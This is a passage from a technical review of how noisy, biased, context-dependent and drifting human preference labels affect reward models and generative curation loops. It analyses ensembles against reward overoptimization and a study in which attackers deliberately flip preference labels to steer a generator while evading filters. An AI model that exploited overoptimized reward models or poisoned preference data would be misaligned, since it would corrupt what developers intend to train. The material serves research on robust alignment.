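|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
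| Oracle | 877 | 914 | 620 | 683 | 37 | 67 |
| Indifferent | 931 | 943 | 743 | 667 | 53 | 44 |
| Skipping | 904 | 920 | 776 | 653 | 55 | 52 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 882 | 623 | 526 | 48 | 42 |
| Mistaken | 692 | 537 | 209 | 140 | 26 | 6 |

MRN leads on all three tasks with the oracle, but PEBBLE leads on all three with the mistaken teacher. MRN's lead is less certain than PEBBLE's because the first four rows average only five runs, which varied widely. On Hammer, MRN's 30-point lead over PEBBLE is barely larger than the standard error of the difference. The last row combines ten runs at each of five error rates up to 30 percent, and PEBBLE's leads there are all more than three standard errors. Cheng and colleagues conclude that algorithms designed to need few labels come to depend too heavily on those labels being right.

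The RIME algorithm discards labels that look wrong and reverses those that look very wrong. When 30 percent of the labels were wrong, doubling the total number of labels raised RIME's success rate at pressing a button from 39 to 80 percent.

### Where people's mistakes fall

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40 percent of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, four times the error rate of the mistaken teacher in B-Pref. With RIME, the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of the students' labels. If the disagreements had been random, those 100 labels would have been worth about four error-free ones. More likely, the students mostly made mistakes on clips that were hard to tell apart, or they had a different idea of a good backflip from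 the experts, which isn't really a mistake.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also gives evidence that errors depend on the item. It finds label noise in public preference datasets whatever the source of the annotations, and describes the noise as concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uniform flips lack this pattern. When the score gap is 6, a user who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the worse answer about once in 400 comparisons, while a user with 25 percent flips picks it about once in four. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a more realistic kind of noise. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and it flips them more often when the two are similar in strength.

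The flip rate is also easy to overestimate from how often human raters disagree. If two raters each make random errors at rate $\varepsilon$, they disagree on $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of the pairs. Two raters who disagree on 25 percent of pairs would therefore each be wrong on about 15 percent. If each were wrong on 25 percent, they would disagree on 37.5 percent.

### Reward-model ensembles with clean and noisy labels

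Whether a remedy for overoptimization works can also depend on label noise. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the gold-model experiment with clean labels and again with 25 percent of them flipped. They justified that rate by noting that annotators often disagree on 25 percent of pairs or more, but by the calculation above, the flip rate may be somewhat high. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's reward model, with 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million.

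They trained five proxies instead of one, using the same data but different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways. The first takes the average. The second, worst-case optimization, takes the lowest score. The third subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance from the average, so an answer loses points if the proxies disagree about it.

Suppose that five proxies all give a good answer 1.5, while four give a bad answer 0 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 10. The bad answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, but the good answer has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 0. The good answer also scores higher when we subtract $\lambda$ times the variance from the average. The bad answer's variance is 16, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it scores $2 - 8 = -6$, while the good answer has no variance and still scores 1.5.

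In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the three methods performed similarly when the labels were clean. All of them prevented overoptimization and improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over a single proxy. With flipped labels, the improvement was up to about 75 percent, but only the other two methods still prevented overoptimization, while averaging did not. If the experiment had used only clean labels, averaging would have seemed sufficient to prevent it.

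For PPO, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered its final score. Disagreement among the proxies explains why caution helped. With noisy labels, their scores differed more from the start, and the variance grew about 2.5 times during training on the average score. It grew by only about 20 percent when the researchers penalized it.

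All five proxies learn from the same labels, so an ensemble can catch errors that differ between proxies, but not errors they all learn from the user.

### Errors that don't cancel out

The same limit applies to groups of raters. If three raters are each right 75 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84.$$

If nine raters each judge 75 percent of the pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 95 percent of the time. But if they are all wrong about the same quarter of the pairs, for example because they all like flattery, the majority is right 75 percent of the time, however many raters there are.

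*ABC-Align* (2026) includes a simulation that separates random error from systematic error. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and human labels reflect it with random noise. A simulated teacher has no such noise, but its weights point in a slightly different direction. If that direction is 45 degrees off, the teacher picks the wrong item in 25 percent of random pairs, the same rate at which AlpacaFarm flips labels. A reward model can still recover the true weights from enough randomly flipped labels. If it is trained on the teacher's labels instead, it learns the teacher's wrong weights, and more labels only reduce the uncertainty in its estimates of them. A generator that moves a fixed distance in the direction of this teacher's weights gets 71 percent of the true reward it would get by moving the same distance in the direction of the true weights.

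Human raters can share errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can push their choices in a consistent direction, and that raters who work under similar conditions may shift together. A reward model is then likely to learn the shift as if it were a preference. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reliably fix this.

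Some systematic errors do less harm than random ones, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded ratings. A systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy fell from 80 percent when a quarter of the labels were random to 53 percent when all of them were. A rater who is uniformly too generous can still put answers in the right order. Systematic errors become dangerous when they favor something the generator can produce more of, such as length.

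AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators make some errors of this kind. They favor the first answer shown, which the researchers countered by randomizing the order. They also favor answers from the model they run on. Four of the 13 run on ChatGPT, which may partly explain why ChatGPT won 61 percent of comparisons when the simulated annotators judged and 53 percent when people did. Using varied annotators doesn't remove such biases, and annotators that run on the same model tend to give similar answers.

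Dubois and colleagues estimated the total bias by comparing the majority of four simulated annotations with the majority of four human ones. The two differed on 38 percent of pairs. Two separate groups of four people would differ on about 30 percent, assuming that they err independently and are as inconsistent as the crowdworkers, so most of the 38 percent is probably random error that remains after taking the majority. Researchers need human labels for the same outputs to find out what the rest consists of.

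### When the mistakes are deliberate

The most harmful errors are those that someone has chosen to do damage. Wei and Zhang study this in the curation loop, with the example of a company that pays people to pick bad pictures on a competitor's site. Suppose that a share $\phi$ of users is malicious and picks by a different score $\tilde{r}$, while the others follow the honest score $r$. When each user chooses from a very large number of candidates, their update rule implies that

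$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde{r}}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde{r}}]}.$$

The second term is the progress due to honest users. The third depends on the covariance, which is positive if malicious users tend to like the same images as honest users, and negative if they tend to like the opposite. The covariance is zero for users who pick at random, so they slow the loop without changing its direction.

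In the earlier example, airplanes start at 10 percent and honest users score them 5 points higher than everything else. If 20 percent of users pick at random, the share of airplanes still rises to 77 percent after one round, 95 after two and 99 after three. If the same 20 percent instead score airplanes 5 points lower, the share levels off at about 80 percent.

Wei and Zhang flipped the labels of 20 percent of image pairs in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where honest users like airplanes best and trucks least. With random flips, the generator still made a fair number of airplanes and automobiles, but the average score fluctuated and the outcome varied widely from run to run. This is worse than the example predicts. One possible reason is that a reward model learns from the flipped labels and then guides the selection, which turns random errors into consistently wrong scores.

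When an algorithm chose which 20 percent of the pairs to flip, the average score fell round after round, and the generator ended up making mostly horses, ships and trucks. Even simple attacks worked. Flipping the pairs with the largest difference in score lowered the average after one round from 6.36 to 5.60, though people rarely get such clear cases wrong by accident.

Adding real photographs to the training data moved the output back towards the real mix of classes, but not towards what the honest users liked. Filtering out suspicious choices is also difficult, because the attack algorithm includes a penalty that keeps its choices from looking unusual. A filter strict enough to catch the attacker's choices could also remove the genuine preferences of minority groups.

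## What is lost when the simulated user ignores context?

People can choose inconsistently without making a mistake. They may choose differently when shown the same output again because they see other options, need the output for another purpose, or have learned something about the system that made it. A classifier that looks at one output at a time gives it the same score each time.

### A second airplane

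The Luce rule makes a strong assumption about the other options. If two options have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the rule implies that

$$\frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = e^{r_1-r_2}$$

in every set that contains both of them. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on a third. This is Luce's axiom, or the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose a picture of an airplane and a picture of a cat have equal scores, so a user picks each half the time. Then a second, nearly identical picture of the airplane is added. The rule gives each of the three pictures a third, so an airplane wins two thirds of the time. A person who treats the two airplanes as one option still picks an airplane half the time, which is a quarter for each airplane picture. The odds between the first airplane and the cat have then gone from 1:1 to 1:2, which the axiom rules out.

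In a curation loop, this difference can change where the generator ends up. Take two users who both pick the airplane from a mixed pair 60 percent of the time. One follows the Luce rule. The other first decides between airplanes and cats, with the same 60 percent chance for airplanes, and then takes any picture of that kind. If airplanes make up a share $a$ of the generator's output, their share of the second user's picks is

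$$a^K + 0.6\left(1 - a^K - (1-a)^K\right).$$

The first term covers sets that contain only airplanes, and the second covers sets that contain both kinds. If the generator starts with 80 percent airplanes and learns the picks perfectly, the shares develop as follows:

| | Luce rule | Similar pictures count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, after one round | 83% | 83% |
| Two candidates, in the end | 100% | 100% |
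| Four candidates, after one round | 85% | 76% |
| Four candidates, in the end | 100% | 68% |

With four candidates, the first user makes airplanes more common and the second makes them less common. The convergence theorem of Ferbach and colleagues doesn't cover the second user, because it assumes the Luce rule. With two candidates, both users behave identically, so researchers can't use pairwise comparisons to tell them apart.

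Reward models have a related problem. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60 percent of people prefer one type of message and 40 percent prefer another. Each query shows two messages of the popular type and one of the other. The popular messages split their supporters and get 30 percent of the choices each, while the third gets 40 percent. A reward model that assumes the Luce rule then scores the less popular type higher, by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$. With one message of each type, it correctly scores the popular type higher, by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

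They also prove when this happens in a simplified model with unlimited data. Suppose that a share $\zeta$ of the generator's messages are of the popular type, and that each query shows $K$ of its messages, with $K$ at least 3. Training against the learned reward then removes the popular type entirely if the share of people who prefer it is below

$$\frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

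For $\zeta = 0.8$ and $K = 4$, the threshold is 66 percent, so a 60 percent majority would lose. The same condition determines whether airplanes become rarer in the loop above, but that loop stops at a mixture.

Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to a single question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also played the annotators, and 30 percent of its annotator prompts asked for the best concise answer. The annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, whether a query contained one or three. A reward model trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. When each training query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50 percent. The three similar GPT-4 answers split 70 percent of the choices, so each got about 23 percent,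 less than the 30 percent for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires that the learned reward stay the same when developers add a copy of an existing answer and every rater values the two equally. The paper makes an exception when the data are too sparse to give accurate win rates, because comparisons with the copy then add information.

Evidence that people's choices depend on the other options comes mainly from psychology. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which irrelevant alternatives influenced choices. It also describes preference reversals, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported for gambles in 1971: people choose one option but give the other a higher number when they rate both. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues,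 2025) lists among known biases the decoy effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that one more popular. Under the Luce rule, a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones, taking the same proportion from each.

Neither paper measures these effects in ratings of AI outputs, and the choices in the Oppenheimer experiment came from GPT-4. The 68 percent in the table is therefore an extreme case, in which the user treats all airplanes as interchangeable. Most people probably fall between the two columns, but it isn't clear where.

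### What the request is for

The best answer also depends on why someone asked. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student might need facts about vitamins for a nutrition class or an economic argument for a business competition, and raters who see only the request have to guess which.

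Suppose 60 percent of raters imagine the nutrition student, 40 percent imagine the business student, and each picks the right essay for the student they imagine. The recorded choices would look exactly like those of a single user who prefers the nutrition essay but errs 40 percent of the time. Two raters would disagree on 48 percent of such requests without either making a mistake. A generator optimized for the average choice would always write about nutrition, so every business student would get the wrong essay.

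Pitis and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in the real context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate. If the model assumes context $\hat c$, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\leq\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

Part of the model's error remains even when it knows the context, and the rest comes from assuming the wrong context. Suppose the nutrition essay is really 2 points better for this student. A model that knows the essay's purpose estimates 1.5, but a model that assumes it is for the business competition estimates −1. Of the second model's 3-point error, 2.5 points come from the wrong context. Collecting more labels without a stated purpose wouldn't remove those 2.5 points.

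To test whether models use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which two contexts reverse the preference between the same two answers. Without the context, no model can do better than chance. People judged 100 examples with a short criterion as the context and 100 with a scenario, and agreed with the intended preference 97 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers also trained a reward model, CARM, on such examples. In a separate test, they told models to prefer bad answers and measured how often the models still chose the answer that users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, had preferred. Lower numbers are better in the last column.

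| Model | Right answer, given a criterion | Right answer, given a scenario | Still chose the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 39.3% |
| CARM (7B) | 98.5% | 96.2% | 51.8% |

Without the instruction to prefer bad answers, UltraRM, an ordinary reward model, agreed with the users 77.1 percent of the time. Adding the instruction hardly changed its judgments. Including context in a simulated user's input therefore doesn't guarantee that the context will affect its judgments.

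The gains were smaller on real preferences. When GPT-4 guessed a context for each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, the models' agreement with users rose by 1 to 8 percentage points. CARM reached 90.9 percent agreement when GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the user's choice, so that score doesn't show how well a model would do if it knew only what the user wanted the answer for.

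One context can also apply to many requests. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test examples as each user would. Without a profile, CARM agreed with these labels 53 percent of the time on average, and only 31 percent for one user. With a profile inferred from 32 of the user's choices, the average rose to 76 percent, close to the 80 percent it reached with the true profile. The users were simulated too, so the experiment shows that CARM can recover a person's preferences as simulated by GPT-4. The researchers call for more data from real people.

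Later work with human raters supports personalization. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Aligning models to individual raters improved predictions of their judgments. The contents of the request explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2 percent, or 7 percent with interactions between traits. Because the requests ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, differences between people accounted for a smaller share of the variation. A single score may be good enough for requests at the extremes but poor for disputed ones.

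### What the rater thinks the system can do

The simulated users in Christiano and colleagues' experiments add up the rewards in a clip of an agent's behavior. A person may also consider what the agent is likely to do next. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 points and a risky one. After the risky action, the agent can make a move that wins 10 points or one that loses 10. If it makes the losing move with probability $q$, the risky action is worth $10 - 20q$ points on average. A rater who believes that $q$ is 0.2 prefers the risky action because they value it at 6 points. If $q$ is really 0.7, the action is worth −4 points, and the rater has trained the agent to take a bad risk.

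The researchers used driving-simulator videos to test whether people's beliefs affect their choices. One group first watched a car drive well and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same path, once faster and once more cautiously. Attention checks and balancing the groups reduced the original 259 participants to 46 per group.

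People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good drive ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group without a video. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about, so it provides little evidence about uncertain raters. Written comments suggest that the videos changed beliefs about the car. But seeing a crash could also make people more cautious by reminding them of danger, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

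Researchers can also give a simulated user beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues did so in a small grid world where a fixed share of the agent's moves was random and falling off a cliff carried a 200-point penalty. When half of the moves were random, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed the agent had perfect control. But when a tenth of the moves were random, labels from the rater who assumed perfect control led to the higher return, 3.11 against 1.47. To build such a user for a real system, researchers would need to know what the system's raters believe.

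### Ratings without a settled preference

Adding the right context helps only if people have a preference in that context. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings don't express a settled preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people's answers to the same policy questions at different times were almost uncorrelated. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give only because someone asked. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, so rewording the question can change the answer.

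This objection is stronger than the objection that raters make mistakes. Correcting a random error means recovering the preference behind it, and here there may be no preference to recover. A frozen classifier hides this problem because it answers consistently. Consistency isn't enough to show a genuine preference, since by that standard the classifier would have more genuine preferences than any person.

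In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as errors in the rating process, and only one as a real but unsettled view.

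These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. The classification also rests on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. For example, someone might give a greeting 10 points after seeing a warmer one, which would be an effect of the other options. The paper also gives different estimates of how often ratings are inconsistent, with 20 percent of similar PRISM pairs in its main table and about 55 percent in an appendix.

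A second analysis uses the harm ratings from PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they consider equivalent, based on one researcher's judgment. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably find the second request less alarming, but that would hardly explain a 100-point difference.

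### Does filtering raters flip 18.6 percent of the labels?

The main text of the paper says that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted how many rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the *less* consistent half.

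The appendix doesn't say how many prompts this analysis covered. If it covered all 150 in PluriHarms, filtering out the inconsistent raters changes 11 percent of the verdicts. Adding both counts gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, which is close to the published 18.6 percent but includes the effect of removing the consistent raters. The published figure therefore shouldn't be used as the effect of filtering without an explanation of how it was calculated.

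It is also unclear whether the filter removes people who have no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues group prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and count raters as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot within a theme compared with their scores on random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately included milder and more harmful prompts. By this measure, someone who rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, looks inconsistent, while someone who rates all five at 90 looks perfectly consistent.

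The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out inconsistent raters may therefore change verdicts by removing people who are more lenient, whose preferences may be just as real. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found no demographic or psychological traits that would let developers identify inconsistent raters in advance.

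### When averaging helps

One reply is that developers don't need every rating to be meaningful, because averages over many people can still be stable. The flipped verdicts came from samples of five raters, which are unreliable even if everyone has a firm opinion. If 60 percent of people consider a prompt harmful, a majority of five random raters agrees with them 68 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 agrees 98 percent of the time.

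The three pairs of equivalent requests give this reply some support. Each average covers 90 to 100 people:

| Topic of the two requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

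For the app, more than a fifth of the raters changed their answer by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. Like other errors that raters share, this gap wouldn't shrink with more raters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such errors can depend on surface features of the text.

Whether averaging is enough depends on the claim. Undecided raters who choose at random don't change which of two training methods wins, just as random label flips don't. But suppose a third of raters are undecided and always pick the longer answer. If the first method produces longer answers and only 45 percent of the other raters prefer it, it still wins 63 percent of comparisons. The ranking is then wrong, and adding more raters doesn't correct it.

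A curation loop would amplify even a very small effect of this kind. Suppose users don't care about brightness, but pick the bright picture from a mixed pair 52 percent of the time because it catches their eye. If they choose among very many candidates by the Luce rule, a generator that starts with half its pictures bright will make more than 90 percent of them bright after 28 rounds.

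## Can a classifier tell us anything about preferences that change over time?

In the brightness example, the pictures change from round to round while the users stay indifferent to brightness, so there is output drift without preference drift. Preference drift would occur if people began to like bright pictures, perhaps because they saw so many of them. To detect it, researchers have to show people the same outputs again later. Stiennon and colleagues' repeated comparisons between the same two sources of summaries were a check of this kind. A frozen classifier would score the same outputs the same way every time, so an experiment that uses one can show output drift but not preference drift.

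Researchers who want to study preference drift with a simulated user therefore have to build the drift into it. Some change the labels on a schedule, and others let the generator's output change the simulated user's preferences.

### Changing the labels on a schedule

Preference data can accumulate over years, and DPO gives old labels the same weight as new ones. If people have changed their minds in the meantime, the old labels act like errors. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of DPO that discounts old data, called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). It multiplies the training loss on each comparison by

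$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where $T$ is the present, $t$ is the time step at which someone made the comparison, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label from the previous time step counts in full, and one from 50 steps before that has 8 percent of the weight.

To test the method, the researchers needed preferences that changed in a known way. They made three datasets, each with 100 time steps.

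- For UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers, one reward model (PairRM) supplied the early labels and another (ArmoRM) the later ones. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81.
- For prompts from HH-RLHF, the labels switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score, either suddenly or gradually.
- For GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey answers from many countries, the labels moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones.

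In the first two datasets, the drift is a switch between reward models, or between two outputs of the same one. The third uses people's answers, but they come from different people in different countries, and nobody in the data changes their mind. (As printed, the formula for the gradual change from helpfulness to safety has its weights the wrong way round, so it jumps to safety at step 33 and drifts back to helpfulness before jumping again. This is presumably a misprint.)

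Son and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each dataset to compare NS-DPO with DPO, IPO and tDPO, which adds the time step to the prompt. They measured how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs in line with the latest preferences. On the survey data, NS-DPO was right more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for the methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped. When preferences changed suddenly and late on most pairs, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. It also matched DPO on data without drift.

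The largest gaps come from old labels that contradict the current preferences. If the switch comes at step 81, 80 percent of the labels are old. If the two reward models also disagree on 95 percent of the pairs, 76 percent of all labels contradict the current preferences, so DPO mostly learns the old ones. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the old labels have only 35 percent of the total weight, and those that contradict the current preferences have 34 percent.

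These changes are extreme. The researchers set the share of pairs on which the reward models disagree, and they report that NS-DPO only matches DPO when that share is 70 percent or less. For the survey data, they kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. A person whose tastes shift a little over a year may be closer to the cases where discounting makes no difference.

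NS-DPO also had an advantage on the HH-RLHF data, because the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch. For a switch at step 80, their formula gives $\gamma = 0.77$, which leaves the old labels with less than 1 percent of the weight. Developers wouldn't know when real users' preferences switched, or whether there was a single switch date at all. The exact value of $\gamma$ may not matter much, though. In a small synthetic experiment, accuracy stayed above 80 percent for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97. A simpler method that drops all data older than a certain age reached similar accuracy in that experiment, but it trained more slowly and was more sensitive to its cutoff.

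The accompanying theorem also assumes a known limit $B_T$ on how much people's preferences drift in total, and uses it to set $\gamma$. If that limit stays the same, the bound on the method's shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard methods with fixed preferences.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that discounting old labels helps if preferences have changed a lot. They don't measure how much or how fast people's preferences change.

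### Letting the generator change the user

The simulated users of Son and colleagues would have changed in the same way if nobody had trained a generator. In the curation loop of Wei and colleagues, the generator causes the change. They describe each image by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as how strongly it resembles an airplane or a cat, and the user by a list of weights $w_t$ for the same features. The user's score for an image is the product of the two, $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$. The user picks by the Luce rule, with a factor $\tau$ that makes choices more or less decisive, and the developers retrain the generator on the picks. After each round, the user moves towards what the new generator produces:

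$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

Here $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average of the features over the generator's output. The adaptation rate $\beta$ sets how far the user moves. At $\beta = 0$ the user would not move, and at $\beta = 1$ they would want exactly the current mix of outputs.

This can reverse the outcome. Suppose that a generator makes 10 percent airplanes and 90 percent cats, and that the user at first scores airplanes half a point higher. The user chooses from a very large number of candidates, and the generator learns the picks perfectly. With $\tau = 1$, the share of airplanes develops as follows:

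| Adaptation rate | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed user) | 58% | 94% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.3% | 0% |

At a rate of 0.3, the user sees so many cats that they prefer cats after two rounds, and their later picks remove the airplanes. At 0.1, the same thing happens more slowly. A fixed classifier can't produce this result, because the generator can only move towards what the classifier already scores highly. But at 0.01, the changing user is hard to tell from a fixed one.

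### Lock-in and the effect of real data

Wei and colleagues prove that without real data, the loop can settle on any single item (which can be a whole class of images). The generator then makes only that item, and the user's weights match it exactly. A loop that starts close enough to such a state approaches it at a geometric rate. They call this "winner lock-in". It requires that no two items have identical features, because a user who can't tell two items apart has no reason to pick one over the other.

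"Close enough" is a strict condition. If the classes have completely separate features and each choice is among very many candidates, the theorem requires the generator to start with more than 87.5 percent of its output in the winning class. The user's weights must also be within 0.25 of that class. The theorem therefore describes the last stage of a lock-in and can't be used to predict which class wins from an even start.

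Adding enough real data changes the result. Let $\eta$ be the share of the training data that comes from the user's picks, with reference data making up the rest. The generator and the user converge to one particular state from any starting point if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

The first constant limits how much a change in the generator's output affects the next round, and the second limits the effect of a change in the user. For a fixed user, the condition is only $\eta L_p < 1$, so allowing for preference drift requires more real data.

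The update rule leaves the user unchanged only if $w = \bar\varphi(p)$, so in the final state the user wants the average of what the generator makes, and their original wishes don't affect the outcome. The paper correctly presents this as stability, but the stable state includes the user's tastes, which are determined by whoever chooses the reference data.

### Did the user's change matter in the CIFAR-10 runs?

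In the main experiment, a pretrained flow model generates 10,000 images per round, and the simulated user picks 5,000 of them. The features are the class probabilities from ResNet-56, an image classifier with at least 93 percent accuracy, rescaled to length 1. The user at first prefers only airplanes. Over 20 rounds without real data, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent. A user who at first preferred cats got mostly cats. With 90 percent real photographs in the training data, the classes stayed close to equal for both users.

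The results match the theory's general predictions, but they would probably look much the same with a fixed user. The adaptation rate was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the initial preference still has a weight of

$$0.99^{20} = 0.82.$$

After 20 rounds, only 18 percent of the user's original preference has been replaced, and much of the replacement also favors airplanes because the generator was making more and more of them. With $\tau = 5$, the user begins by scoring airplanes 5 points above everything else. Even if the new 18 percent favored no class, the gap would still be 4.1 points. With either gap, a user choosing between an airplane and an image of another class picks the airplane at least 98 percent of the time.

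The paper's appendix supports this reading. Of the adaptation rates it discusses, 0.01 gave the strongest concentration on airplanes, while 0.3 slowed it. The researchers explain that the faster user adjusts to the generator's mixed output before airplanes have taken over. If the ten classes stayed equally common for five rounds, a rate of 0.3 would shrink the gap from 5 points to $5 \times 0.7^5 = 0.84$, and a rate of 0.01 only to 4.75. As airplanes became more common, they pulled the user's preference back toward them. In these runs, preference drift delayed the lock-in instead of causing it. When the researchers varied the share of real data, they attributed the shift in the output to that share and not to changes in the user.

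The runs with real data are a weak test of the convergence theorem, partly because they use a much larger $\eta$ than the theorem allows. At $\tau = 5$, $L_p + 2L_w$ is about $1.07 \times 10^{10}$, so the theorem requires $\eta$ to be below $9.4 \times 10^{-11}$. The run used $\eta = 0.1$, about a billion times more. A single synthetic image in a training set of 5,000 would exceed the limit by a factor of about two million. Wei and colleagues call the constants worst-case and say that larger shares work in practice. That may be true, but then the theorem doesn't explain the result.

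As in Ferbach and colleagues' run with real photographs, the mix of real and generated images explains most of the result. With 90 percent real images, each class makes up between 9 and 19 percent of the training data. With 50 percent real images, airplanes can make up at most 55 percent, and in the experiment their share settled at around 50 percent.

The second reason is that the theorem predicts that both the outputs and the users will converge, but the two generators ended up alike while their users still differed. After 20 rounds at a rate of 0.01, about 82 percent of the initial difference between the airplane lover and the cat lover remained. Reducing it to 5 percent would take almost 300 rounds.

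Other generators gave similar results. In three runs with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in steps, airplanes made up 58 to 59 percent of the images after ten rounds. GPT-2 was trained on news articles for a user who preferred sports, and within ten rounds more than 90 percent of its output was about sports. Both experiments used the same slow adaptation rate, so they extend the evidence for output drift to other generators but add little about preference drift.

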